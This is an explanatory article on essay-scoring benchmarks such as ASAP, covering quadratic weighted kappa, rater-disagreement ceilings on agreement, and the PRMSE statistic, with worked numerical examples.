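# What Essay-Scoring Benchmarks Can Show: Rater Disagreement, Narrow Writing Prompts and Unscored Test Sets

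## How an essay-scoring benchmark works and what is inferred from it

Automated essay scoring is the use of a computer program to score essays, usually with the aim of matching the score a trained human would give. Work on it goes back to Ellis Page's Project Essay Grader of 1966. The practical motive is cost. Ke and Ng point out in their survey, *Automated Essay Scoring*, that people write millions of essays every year for tests such as the SAT and the GRE, and all of them have to be marked. Most programs give a holistic score, one score for the whole essay. Some also give trait scores, each for a single aspect such as organization or grammar.

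Early essay-scoring programs ran on hand-written rules, according to *Automated Essay Scoring* (Li and Ng, 2024), a later position paper with the same main title as the survey. One of these programs, e-rater, judged organization by checking for five paragraphs: an introduction, three paragraphs with a point and some evidence each, and a conclusion. Once collections of scored essays became public in the early 2010s, researchers began to train programs on them, first with features they designed themselves and then with neural networks. More recently, some have given a large language model the essay and the scoring guide and asked it for a score.

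Researchers compare these programs using benchmarks, which are public collections of essays that human raters have already scored, together with an agreed way of measuring how close a program's scores come to the human ones. The best known is the essay set of the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition held in 2012. A program that agrees closely with the ASAP scores tends to be called a reliable scorer, but that is a bigger inference than it looks.

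### One essay, from prompt to score

In essay scoring, a prompt is the writing task a student answers. For ASAP's prompt 1, eighth-graders read a few lines for and against the view that computers benefit society. They then wrote a letter to their local newspaper to persuade readers of their opinion on the effects of computers.

Li and Ng print one of these letters. Its writer thinks computers are good for people because they let you look things up for a school paper, find entertainment (the letter mentions MySpace and Twitter) and talk to people in other countries by web camera. The letter has misspellings and uses "so as you can see" three times. In places, the placeholder "@CAPS1" appears where the student evidently wrote "My". Ke and Ng explain that the makers of ASAP removed names and most other capitalized words before release, and that the paragraph breaks were lost too. Programs therefore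 score a text with less information than the one the student handed in.

Raters score with a rubric, a written description of what each score point requires. Prompt 1 has a six-point rubric. A 2 is for an under-developed letter that lists general reasons with little explanation and has little or no organization. A 3 is for a letter that may take a position but supports it inadequately, with minimal elaboration and some organization. A 4 requires adequately elaborated reasons and satisfactory organization. Li and Ng give this letter a 3. It takes a position, but it names some websites without explaining how computers improve anyone's access to entertainment. It has a beginning, three points and an end, but the ideas within each point are poorly connected. It addresses a newspaper but doesn't make clear what the writer wants the editor to do.

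The rubric separates a 3 from its neighbours with words like "some", "adequate" and "satisfactory", and a careful rater could find the reasons in this letter list-like enough for a 2. This is one reason two trained raters score every ASAP essay. Their ratings determine a final "resolved score", which serves as the reference score, the human-derived number against which researchers compare a program's score. The rule for combining the ratings varies between prompts, and for prompt 1 they are added. Li and Ng print only the single rubric score, but if both raters gave this letter a 3, its reference score would be 6 on a scale from 2 to 12. If they gave it a 3 and a 4, it would be 7.

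A program then scores the same letter. Suppose it has trained on several hundred other letters about computers to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the reference scores, which *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) describes as the usual training method. It might output 6.7, which rounds to a valid score of 7, one point above a reference score of 6. Repeating this for every test essay produces two columns of whole numbers, one human and one machine, and everything the benchmark can report about the program comes from those columns.

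The program in this example has learned about good writing only from the reference scores. The Hewlett Foundation, which sponsored the competition, said in its 2012 press release announcing the winners that scoring programs "do not independently assess the merits of an essay" and instead predict how a person would have scored it.

### The ASAP essays

The Foundation, an American charity that makes grants in education, paid for the competition because it wanted state tests to include more writing. Those tests consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to mark, and the Foundation argued that tests influence what schools teach. It also hoped that teachers would set more writing if software could help with the marking. Kaggle, a company that runs data-prediction contests, hosted the competition. The essays came from state standardized tests that educators had already scored,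 and the team whose program came closest to the educators' scores won. About 250 participants submitted more than 2,500 entries. The top three teams shared $100,000, and none of the winners had a background in education.

The part of the set with public scores contains 12,978 essays on eight prompts. The figures below come from *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026); the lengths are rounded averages.

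| Prompt | Genre | Grade | Essays | Average length (words) | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 8 | 1,783 | 350 | 2–12 |
| 2 | Argument | 10 | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Response to a source text | 10 | 1,726 | 150 | 0–3 |
| 4 | Response to a source text | 10 | 1,772 | 150 | 0–3 |
| 5 | Response to a source text | 8 | 1,805 | 150 | 0–4 |
| 6 | Response to a source text | 10 | 1,800 | 150 | 0–4 |
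| 7 | Narrative | 7 | 1,569 | 250 | 0–24 |
| 8 | Narrative | 10 | 723 | 650 | 0–60 |

Genre means the kind of writing a prompt calls for. For the four source-based prompts, students read a text and then answered a question about it. For prompt 4, for example, they read a short story about a Vietnamese girl in the United States who has just failed a driving test, and explained why the author ended it with a particular paragraph. These answers are short and are scored on scales of four or five points. *Rubric-Specific Approach to Automated Essay Scoring with Augmentation Training* (Cho, Jang and Yoon, 2023) reports that prompts 3 and 4 share one rubric, as do prompts 5 and 6. It also gives the range for prompt 7 as 0–30, where Jin and colleagues give 0–24, but this difference does not affect the agreement statistic.

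Researchers still test on this set fourteen years later. Li and Ng called it arguably the most used collection in the field. *S-GRADES* (2026), which brings fourteen scoring datasets onto one platform, describes it as a key benchmark and separately lists the newer ASAP 2.0, which has its own essays. Jin and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud trained a language model to write feedback on an essay and then score it, and tested the scores on ASAP alone. The model's agreement was 0.839 on prompt 1 and averaged 0.803 over the eight prompts.

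### Quadratic weighted kappa

Those two figures are values of quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which was the only measure in the 2012 competition and has been the standard one since. QWK measures agreement, corrected for chance, and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less than that.

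Suppose a set of N essays has scores on a scale with K points. Let Oᵢⱼ be the number of essays with reference score i and program score j. Let Eᵢⱼ be the number one would expect in that cell if the two scores had nothing to do with each other, which is the number of essays with reference score i times the number with program score j, divided by N. Each cell has a weight

wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

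and then

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ).

The numerator is the total penalty for the program's scores. The denominator is the average total penalty if the same scores were assigned to the essays in random order. The divisor (K − 1)² appears in both and cancels, so the ratio can be calculated from plain squared differences. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the maximum score for prompt 7 is 24 or 30, since only scores that were awarded enter the sums.

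Here are ten invented essays on a scale from 1 to 6, with two invented programs.

| Essay | Reference score | Program A | Squared difference | Program B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
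| 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 4 |

A program that makes four one-point errors receives the same penalty as a program that makes one two-point error, because each error is squared and 2² = 4.

The chance penalty is found by comparing each reference score with all ten of the program's scores, averaging the squared differences, and adding up the averages for the ten essays. For program A, the squared differences from a reference score of 2 add up to 52, an average of 5.2. The average is 2.2 for a reference score of 3, 1.2 for 4, 2.2 for 5 and 5.2 for 6. One essay has a reference score of 2, two have 3, four have 4, two have 5 and one has 6, so the chance penalty is 5.2 + 4.4 + 4.8 + 4.4 + 5.2 = 24. Program A therefore has a QWK of 1 − 4/24 = 0.83.

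The same sum for program B is 20, which gives 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Program B's result is lower than program A's, even though B matched the human score on nine essays out of ten and A on only six. Because B gave the weakest essay a 4 and so never awarded a 2, its scores are more bunched than A's. Randomly shuffling them would therefore produce a smaller penalty, and the actual penalty of 4, which is the same for both programs, is a larger fraction of that smaller number.

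The same errors produce a lower QWK when the essays' scores are closer together. If the essay that earned a 2 is replaced by one that earned a 3, and the 6 by a 5, and program A scores both new essays correctly, it still makes four one-point errors on ten essays. But the chance penalty drops from 24 to 12, and QWK falls from 0.83 to 0.67.

The number of score points also affects QWK. The scale for the ten essays in the table can be merged into three bands, with 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as middle, and 5 and 6 as high. Two of program A's four errors then disappear because the scores being compared both fall in the middle band, but its QWK drops to 0.72. Program B's only error becomes a one-band error, and its QWK rises to 0.83. This reverses the programs' ranking, although no essay has been rescored.

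A third thing QWK picks up is a constant bias. A program that puts every one of the ten essays exactly one point too low has them in perfect order, and its correlation with the reference scores is 1. Its QWK is 0.71. Uto writes the general relation this way, with r for the correlation, m for the means and s for the standard deviations of the program's scores (p) and the reference scores (r):

QWK ≈ r × 2sₚsᵣ / (sₚ² + sᵣ² + (mₚ − mᵣ)²).

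Uto presents this as a close approximation, but it is exact for whole-number scores like those in the example when the variances are computed by dividing by N. The fraction on the right equals 1 when the program's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores, and is smaller otherwise.

Prompts 3 and 4 have the same rubric and 0 to 3 scale, but Cho and colleagues report that about 18 percent of the essays on prompt 4 got a zero, compared with about 2 percent on prompt 3. All six earlier programs in their comparison have a higher QWK on prompt 4, mostly by more than a tenth, and so does Jin and colleagues' model (0.829 against 0.735). The larger share of zeros probably explains some of that gap, but the two prompts also use different source texts, and one set of answers may be easier to score.

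Constant bias also lowers QWK. When Jin and colleagues asked two general-purpose language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, to score the essays without any training on scored examples, their average QWKs were 0.430 and 0.446, and both models scored systematically too low. Having each model explain why the essay did not deserve the next score down raised the averages to 0.471 and 0.506. A low QWK of this kind combines the effects of poor ordering of the essays and a harsh standard, and separating them requires the correlation or the raw scores.

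Cho and colleagues argue that because most students write essays of middling quality, a program gains more by scoring those essays correctly than by finding the few students who are struggling or gifted, who may be the ones a school most wants to find. This is true in that a one-point error counts the same anywhere on the scale and there are more essays in the middle. But the effect is easy to overstate, because a program that gave every essay in the table a 4 would have a QWK of exactly 0, even though it would be within one point on eight essays out of ten.

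When papers report a single figure for ASAP, it is the plain average of the QWKs for its eight prompts. So prompt 8, with 723 essays and a 61-point scale, counts as much as prompt 5, with 1,805 essays and a five-point scale.

### Reliability and validity

People who work on educational tests keep two questions apart that everyday talk about "reliable" scores runs together.

Reliability concerns consistency. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, treats each rating as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average an essay would get from an unlimited number of comparable raters. Nobody can observe it. The error is whatever made this particular rater, on this particular afternoon, land above or below that average. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores:

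reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

If true scores have a variance of 1.0 and errors a variance of 0.25, reliability is 1.0/1.25, or 0.8.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. It is therefore a property of claims about the score, not of the dataset or the program. These claims usually involve a construct, which is the ability or quality the score is meant to measure, such as skill in written argument.

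Two raters can agree perfectly because both reward length. If each gives one point per hundred words, up to six, a 600-word letter that repeats the same thought gets a 6 from both, and a well-argued 200-word letter gets a 2 from both. Human–human agreement, meaning the agreement between two raters who scored the same essays independently, is then perfect, and their QWK is 1 provided the letters don't all get the same score. If every comparable rater has the same habit, the error variance is zero and reliability is also 1. The repetitive letter's true score is 6, because a true score in this theory is only the average that such raters would give. A program that only counted words would agree with them perfectly.

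The scores are excellent evidence of the score these two raters would give the next letter, but they are not evidence that its writer can argue.

Nobody could detect the problem from the scores alone, however many there were. One would have to read the essays, bring in raters with different training, or check the scores against another measure of the students' writing. Length also has some bearing on quality, because the rubric for prompt 1 rewards elaborated reasons, which take more words to write. Ke and Ng report that length correlates strongly with holistic scores, which one would expect whether raters were rewarding development or length itself.

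Consistency still matters for validity, because raters who look for all the right qualities but score erratically give weak evidence about any one student.

### From agreement on ASAP to a reliable scorer

The benchmark invites readers to judge scorers in use from their agreement with human scores on one collection of essays. The Hewlett Foundation's press release is a clear example of this inference. It reported that the contest had shown that software performed extremely well, and that this would pave the way for states to put more writing in their tests. A companion study of commercial scoring software had found that the programs could replicate the scores of trained educators, in some cases "proving to be more reliable".

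Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The reference scores track the quality of the essays.
2. QWK measures how close a program's scores come to the reference scores.
3. The prompts and genres in the benchmark stand for those the program will meet in use.
4. The program has not seen the test essays before, and every program in the comparison faces the same ones.

The inference from these is that a program with a high QWK on the benchmark is a reliable scorer, in the everyday sense that a school or testing agency could depend on it.

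Agreement with the raters shows that a system scores essays well only if the reference scores track essay quality. This premise covers the raters, their rubric and the rule for combining two ratings into one score. The raters in the word-counting example would make it false without affecting the other three premises.

The premise about QWK lets people reduce the gaps between two columns of scores to a single number and compare it with a standard, commonly a minimum of 0.70. The premise has to hold across scales of very different lengths and groups of essays whose scores vary by very different amounts, because the published average mixes them.

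Extending the result from these eight tasks, which American students in grades 7 to 10 answered, to new tasks depends on the premise about prompts and genres. Researchers distinguish within-prompt scoring, where a program is trained and tested on different essays for the same prompt, from cross-prompt scoring, where it is tested on a prompt that was absent from its training. Jin and colleagues used within-prompt scoring, as does most work on ASAP.

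The last premise requires test essays that are new to the program, because a program that had already seen them with their scores could do well from memory. It also requires that no program get easier essays than another, because otherwise a difference between their results means little. Competitions normally meet both requirements by holding back a test set. For ASAP, the official validation and test essays were released without their scores, so researchers use cross-validation instead. They divide the scored essays into five parts, train on three, use the fourth to choose among versions of the program, and test on the fifth, rotating until every part has been used for testing. Cho and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both use the same published division into five.

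Not every claim needs all four premises. The claim that one program predicts the ASAP reference scores better than another needs only the premises about QWK and about the test essays. The claim that a program will score next year's eighth-grade letters about computers much as the ASAP raters would have done also assumes that next year's students write roughly as the students in the collection did. Using the program for another writing task also requires the premise about prompts, and telling a student that the score shows how well he or she writes requires the one about quality.

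## Random disagreement between raters and the limit it sets on measured agreement

If two other raters had marked the letter about computers, its reference score could easily have been 7 instead of 6, and a program that predicted 6 would have been wrong by a point. Human ratings bring errors like this into every essay-scoring benchmark, and the errors limit the agreement any program can reach, even one that judges every essay perfectly. Researchers can estimate this limit from the ratings themselves if the raters' errors meet a few conditions.

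### The classical model of a rating

For the rating that rater j gives to essay i, Uto writes the classical sum of true score and error as

Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where T is the true score and ε is this rater's error on this essay. To calculate anything from this, one has to assume something about the errors:

- Over many raters, the errors average zero.
- The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so a strong essay is no more likely than a weak one to get a rating that is too high.
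- Two raters' errors on the same essay are unrelated to each other. If one rater is a point too generous, the other is no more likely to be generous.
- The errors have the same variance for every rater and every essay.

Together these treat disagreement as noise, of the sort that comes from tiredness, carelessness or a misreading.

Averaging two ratings reduces the noise, because the two errors sometimes point in opposite directions and cancel. If each error has variance Var(ε) and the errors are unrelated, their average has half that variance. Write R₁ for the reliability of one rating and R₂ for the reliability of the average of two. Then

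R₁ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(ε))

R₂ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(ε)/2) = 2R₁ / (1 + R₁).

Suppose true scores have a variance of 0.70 and the errors in single ratings have a variance of 0.30. One rating then has a reliability of 0.70/1.00 = 0.70. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance to 0.15, which raises the reliability to 0.70/0.85 = 0.82.

### Two limits on a program's agreement

Now imagine a program that outputs the true score of every essay. Researchers compare it with the averaged rating, which is the true score plus an averaged error. Because that error is unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between the program and the averaged rating is just Var(T). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

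Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(average)) = SD(T) / SD(average) = √R₂.

In the example, the agreement ceiling is √0.82, or about 0.91. No program whose errors are unrelated to the raters' errors can correlate more highly with these reference scores.

QWK equals the correlation when the program's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference scores, so √R₂ is also the ceiling for QWK. True scores vary less than averaged ratings, though, because the ratings also contain error variance. In the example, a perfect program that reported the true scores unchanged would get a QWK of 0.90, and would have to spread its scores slightly more widely to reach 0.91.

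Uto also derives the correlation for a program meant to stand in for one human, which this reference calls the one-rater level. The program's score is the true score plus an error that has the same variance as a rater's error and is unrelated to it. The covariance is again Var(T), but the program's scores now have the standard deviation of a single rating, so the correlation is √(R₁ × R₂). In the example, that is √(0.70 × 0.82), or 0.76.

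The correlation between the two human raters is lower still, because both sets of scores contain the full error of a single rating. It equals Var(T)/Var(X), which is R₁, or 0.70. The raters' QWK will be a little lower than that if one rater is harsher than the other.

Noisier rating lowers all three numbers, but it lowers the ceiling least. If the error variance in the example doubles to 0.60, human–human agreement drops from 0.70 to 0.54, the one-rater level from 0.76 to 0.61, and the ceiling from 0.91 to 0.84.

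Uto checked the formulas on simulated scores from two raters for 1,000 essays, rounded to whole points on a scale from 0 to 10, at five levels of rater error. At the highest level of error, the two raters had a QWK of 0.482 with each other, and a program that gave every essay its true score reached 0.797 against their average. The formula's estimate for that program was 0.806. At all five levels, the estimate was too high by about 0.01 or less.

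### Why a program can beat human–human agreement

Researchers in language technology have often treated human–human agreement as the highest agreement a program could achieve. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses a large set of simulations to argue against this, and the classical model shows why the assumption can be wrong. If a third human rater in the example is exactly as good as the other two, she will correlate with their average at 0.76, although the first two correlate with each other at only 0.70. Her correlation is higher because averaging the two raters' scores reduces random error.

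A trained program's scores can also contain less noise than the individual ratings it learned from. The program fits a pattern to hundreds of essays together, and the errors in their ratings largely cancel if they are random.

Dividing such a program's correlation with the averaged rating by the ceiling removes the effect of the raters' noise and gives its correlation with the true scores. In the example, a program that correlates 0.80 with the average correlates 0.80/0.91, or 0.88, with the true scores. The corresponding figure is √0.70, or 0.84, for one rater and 0.91 for the average of two, so the program is a better guide to true scores than one rater but worse than the average of two. To match the two-rater average, it would need a correlation of 0.82 with the averaged rating.

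A program that correlates at 0.72 with the average of the two human scores also exceeds human–human agreement, but its correlation with true scores is only 0.79, lower than either human's. In this example, if a program's correlation with the average is between 0.70 and 0.76, a paper could correctly report that it exceeds human–human agreement even though it makes more error than the rater it might replace.

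The same thing happens outside essay scoring. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and the average QWK between their labels was 0.531. An automatic judge's QWK with each person was between 0.532 and 0.581, which is what one might expect of a fifth person. Its QWK with the majority label was 0.729, higher than that of any pair of humans.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compares four programs with human raters on French essays written for language certification. Three of the programs had an error of 0.08 relative to the reference levels, the fourth had 0.15, and the human raters had 0.19. The paper rightly warns against reading this as superhuman performance, since the raters' collective judgment defines the reference.

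### Ceilings for ASAP and ELLIPSE

Uto estimated the ceilings for ASAP from the two ratings that come with each essay, by comparing how much ratings of the same essay differ with how much the essays differ from one another. He also adjusted BERT, a general language model, to predict the scores on each prompt separately. For comparison, he quoted published results for NPCR, a stronger program that learns by comparing pairs of essays. All figures in the table are QWKs or limits on QWK.

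| ASAP prompt | Ceiling | One-rater level | Human–human | BERT | NPCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.915 | 0.777 | 0.721 | 0.803 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.698 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.818 | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.764 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.847 |
| 6 | 0.935 | 0.824 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.858 |
| 7 | 0.916 | 0.778 | 0.721 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
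| 8 | 0.879 | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.723 | 0.779 |
| Average | 0.926 | 0.805 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.817 |

On average across the prompts, NPCR agrees with the reference scores slightly better than a single rater would, but it is still about 0.11 below the ceiling. The results vary a good deal by prompt, and NPCR is above the single-rater level on five prompts and below it on prompts 2, 3 and 4.

NPCR has similar QWKs on prompts 2 and 8, 0.750 and 0.779, but it reaches 79 percent of the ceiling on prompt 2 and 89 percent on prompt 8. The ceilings differ because the raters agreed well on prompt 2 and worse on prompt 8 than on any other prompt. The raters evidently agreed on something in the prompt 2 essays that neither program picked up.

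Uto warns that the NPCR column is not strictly comparable with the others. His formulas require a reference score equal to the mean or sum of the two ratings, but ASAP's resolved scores follow other rules on several prompts. He therefore rebuilt the reference scores as means for prompts 2 to 6 and plain sums for prompts 1, 7 and 8. NPCR appears to have used the original resolved scores, which match his only on prompts 1 and 7. It exceeds the one-rater level on those prompts by 0.08 and 0.06, so that result is fairly reliable. The BERT program's results are comparable on every prompt, and they exceed the one-rater level only on prompts 1, 7 and 8.

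He also gives no margins of error for the limits, and says they still need to be calculated. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between a program's result and a limit in this table may therefore be due to chance.

His other dataset was ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay on six traits, and the pairs were random, as the classical model requires. The stronger program on this dataset is MTAA.

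| ELLIPSE trait | Ceiling | One-rater level | Human–human | BERT | MTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.504 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Syntax | 0.817 | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.690 |
| Vocabulary | 0.799 | 0.547 | 0.469 | 0.534 | 0.670 |
| Phraseology | 0.814 | 0.573 | 0.496 | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Grammar | 0.828 | 0.597 | 0.522 | 0.592 | 0.720 |
| Conventions | 0.823 | 0.588 | 0.511 | 0.564 | 0.710 |
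| Average | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

The raters agreed much less than on ASAP, so the gap between human–human agreement (0.501) and the ceiling (0.816) is wide. BERT beats human–human agreement on five of the six traits, and by that standard it would count as being as good as a human rater, but it falls short of the one-rater level on all six.

MTAA is well above the one-rater level on every trait. Its average correlation with the reference scores is 0.717, and dividing by the ceiling gives a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores. The two-rater average reaches 0.82, so on these figures MTAA would be a better guide to the true scores than two trained raters combined. The comparison is loose because MTAA's developers merged the official training and test essays and divided them again, so their test essays differ from Uto's. The true scores also include any habit that all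 26 raters share, as with the raters who counted words.

### The same program against different raters

These limits differ between datasets, which makes it harder to compare programs across them. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, measured this effect in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. They simulated true scores because nobody can observe real ones.

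They drew true scores for 10,000 responses, matching the mean and spread of human scores on a large real test scored from 1 to 6. They then created 200 raters by adding random errors to the true scores and rounding to whole points. The raters were in four groups of 50, with average correlations between two raters in the same group of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. They also created 25 scoring systems in five grades of quality, ranging from no better than giving every response the same score to almost perfect.

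One good system's scores correlated with the true scores at about 0.91. They were also compared with the average of two raters, using 50 pairs of raters with low agreement and 50 with high agreement. The correlation averaged 0.69 for the low-agreement raters and 0.86 for the high-agreement raters, although the system's scores were identical in both cases.

The classical model predicts both figures. When raters correlate at 0.40, their averaged score has a reliability of 0.57, which sets a ceiling of 0.76, and 0.91 × 0.76 is 0.69. When they correlate at 0.80, the ceiling is 0.94, and 0.91 × 0.94 is 0.86.

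When Loukina and colleagues evaluated all 25 systems against the same pair of raters, the usual statistics ranked them correctly. The rankings were no longer correct when each system had its own pair of raters, as happens when research groups test on different data. Most of the statistics still put the worst group of systems last, but they could not reliably separate the rest.

Testing organizations commonly try to correct for rater noise by subtracting the program–human correlation from the human–human correlation and calling the difference degradation. A negative value means that the program agrees with the raters better than they agree with each other. The method assumes that noise lowers both correlations equally, but in the simulation it did not. For the one good system, degradation ranged from −0.05 to −0.30, and the system looked best with the least reliable raters.

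Human–human correlation is R₁, which contains the noise of both raters. The program's correlation with their average falls only with √R₂, which is much less sensitive to noise. As the raters get worse, human–human correlation therefore falls faster than the program's correlation, and the program seems to pull further ahead.

The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison between systems. A nearly perfect system whose raters correlate with each other at 0.80 has a correlation of about 0.94 with their average, so its degradation is −0.14. A middling system that correlates at 0.86 with the true scores, and whose raters correlate at only 0.40, has a correlation of about 0.65 with their average. Its degradation is −0.25, which makes it the better system by this measure. Loukina and colleagues found that some of their near-perfect systems ranked below some of the middling ones in this way.

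### Correcting for rater error with PRMSE

Averaging more ratings per essay would solve the problem, because the average would approach the true score, but few testing programs could afford enough of them. In the simulation, the results took at least ten additional ratings per response to stabilize, and more if the raters agreed poorly.

The alternative that Loukina and colleagues recommend is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It compares the program's scores with the true scores:

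PRMSE = 1 − MSE(T, M) / Var(T).

M is the program's score, and MSE(T, M) is its average squared distance from the true score, T. A value of 1 means the program predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score.

Neither quantity on the right is observable, but both can be estimated for a whole set of essays if two raters scored each one. The formulas come from RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for free software that researchers at ETS wrote for checking scoring programs. They start with the variance of the rater errors, which is half the average squared difference between the two ratings:

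Var(ε) = Σ (H₁ − H₂)² / 2N.

The average of two ratings has noise variance Var(ε)/2, half that of a single rating. Subtracting this from the mean squared distance between the program's scores and the averaged ratings leaves the program's mean squared distance from the true scores. Subtracting it from the variance of the averaged ratings leaves the variance of the true scores.

In the earlier example, Var(ε) is 0.30 and the averaged ratings have a variance of 0.85. Suppose the mean squared difference between the program's scores and those averages is 0.29. Subtracting 0.15, the rater error variance left in the averages, reduces 0.29 to 0.14 and 0.85 to 0.70, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.14/0.70 = 0.80. Without this correction, the same calculation gives R², which is 1 − 0.29/0.85 = 0.66.

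If much less reliable raters score the same essays, with an error variance of 1.00, the program's mean squared error against their average rises to 0.64 and the variance of that average to 1.20. R² falls to 0.47, but PRMSE is still 1 − 0.14/0.70, or 0.80. In the simulation, R² for the good system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE ranged only from 0.76 to 0.82. The value against the simulated true scores was 0.80. PRMSE also ranked the 25 systems correctly when each was evaluated against different raters.

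This estimate requires a second human score for at least some of the essays. Loukina and colleagues advise double-scoring at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, though 500 may be enough if the raters correlate above 0.65. The number of double-scored responses matters, not their percentage of the total. With 100 double-scored responses and raters in low agreement, estimates for the same system had a range of 1.01, and some were near 1.6, which is impossible for a true value. With 1,000, the range was 0.24 for those raters and 0.06 for the raters who agreed most. Several raters should each score different essays, and the two sets of ratings should have similar means and variances.

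ASAP has two ratings for every essay, so researchers can calculate PRMSE for all eight prompts. The estimates of rater error are least reliable for prompt 8, which is the only prompt with fewer than 1,000 essays and the one on which raters agreed least. RSMTool, which can calculate PRMSE, excludes essays with a human score of zero by default. This would discard a large part of the data for prompt 4, where zeros are common.

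PRMSE is little help in choosing between two programs tested against the same ratings, because the correction is the same for both. It is useful for comparing prompts or datasets, or for judging how good a program is in absolute terms. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports PRMSE alongside QWK for AI graders in schools.

PRMSE and QWK can disagree, partly because they are highest at different spreads of scores. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, break PRMSE into the squared correlation between program and true scores, minus penalties for a wrong mean and a wrong spread. The best spread for PRMSE is the standard deviation of the true scores multiplied by that correlation, so the weaker the correlation, the closer a program's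 scores should stay to the mean. QWK is highest when the program's scores are as spread out as the human ones.

The program described earlier has a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores. If it uses the cautious spread, its PRMSE and its QWK against the averaged rating are both 0.78. If its scores are stretched to match the spread of the human scores, QWK rises to 0.80 and PRMSE falls to 0.73. In *Impact of Categorization and Scaling on Classification Agreement and Prediction Accuracy Statistics*, Wang and Dorans (2021) found that, in general, scaling a program's scores to the mean and spread of the human scores raises QWK but lowers accuracy. Tuning a program for an ASAP leaderboard therefore makes it give more extreme scores than its evidence warrants.

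Differences in the spread of scores cannot explain every conflict between QWK and PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item on which a program had a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. Under the classical model, a QWK of 0.86 with nearly equal means implies a PRMSE above 0.4 if both are calculated from the same responses. Perhaps the double-scored sample was unlike the rest, or too small to give a good estimate of rater error. Loukina and colleagues advise using PRMSE together with other measures, and this case supports that advice.

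### How well the assumptions hold

The raters' independence matters most, because everything above depends on treating agreement between raters as evidence that their scores are correct. If the second rater can see the first one's score, or if the two discuss hard essays, they will agree more often than they would if they judged separately. This raises the estimated reliability, and therefore the supposed ceiling, without making the scores any better. Uto acknowledges that the real ceiling may be lower than his formula gives when raters err in the same direction.

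Some measurement software offers a rough check on whether raters are independent. It estimates each rater's harshness and each essay's quality, and from those calculates how often raters should give identical scores. Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, part of the manual for one such program, has an example with 17,838 exact agreements where about 13,063 were expected. Such an excess suggests that the raters are not independent, and the manual gives an approximate formula for reducing the reliability to match. If raters were expected to agree exactly on 50 percent of essays but agreed on 60 percent, a reliability of 0.82 would fall to 0.78, and the ceiling would drop from 0.91 to 0.89. The check requires knowing which rater scored which essay, and ASAP's documentation doesn't even make clear how it paired its raters.

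The assumption of equal error does worse. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, applied Uto's formulas to recordings of 140 people speaking English, most of them learners, each scored by about 80 trained raters. The average of these ratings, the consensus, is almost free of noise (its reliability is 0.979 for fluency), so each rater can be compared with it directly. The implied reliability of a single rater is 0.371, from which the formula predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, between one rater and the consensus. The raters' actual correlations averaged 0.62.

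That is an impressive match, but the average of 0.62 hides large differences between raters. The median rater had 0.73 and the best had 0.88, so some raters must have been very poor. A program that reached 0.65 would have passed the one-rater level and still done worse than more than half of the raters. If the ASAP raters were equally mixed, the level of 0.805 in Uto's table is too low a bar for a program meant to replace a good rater.

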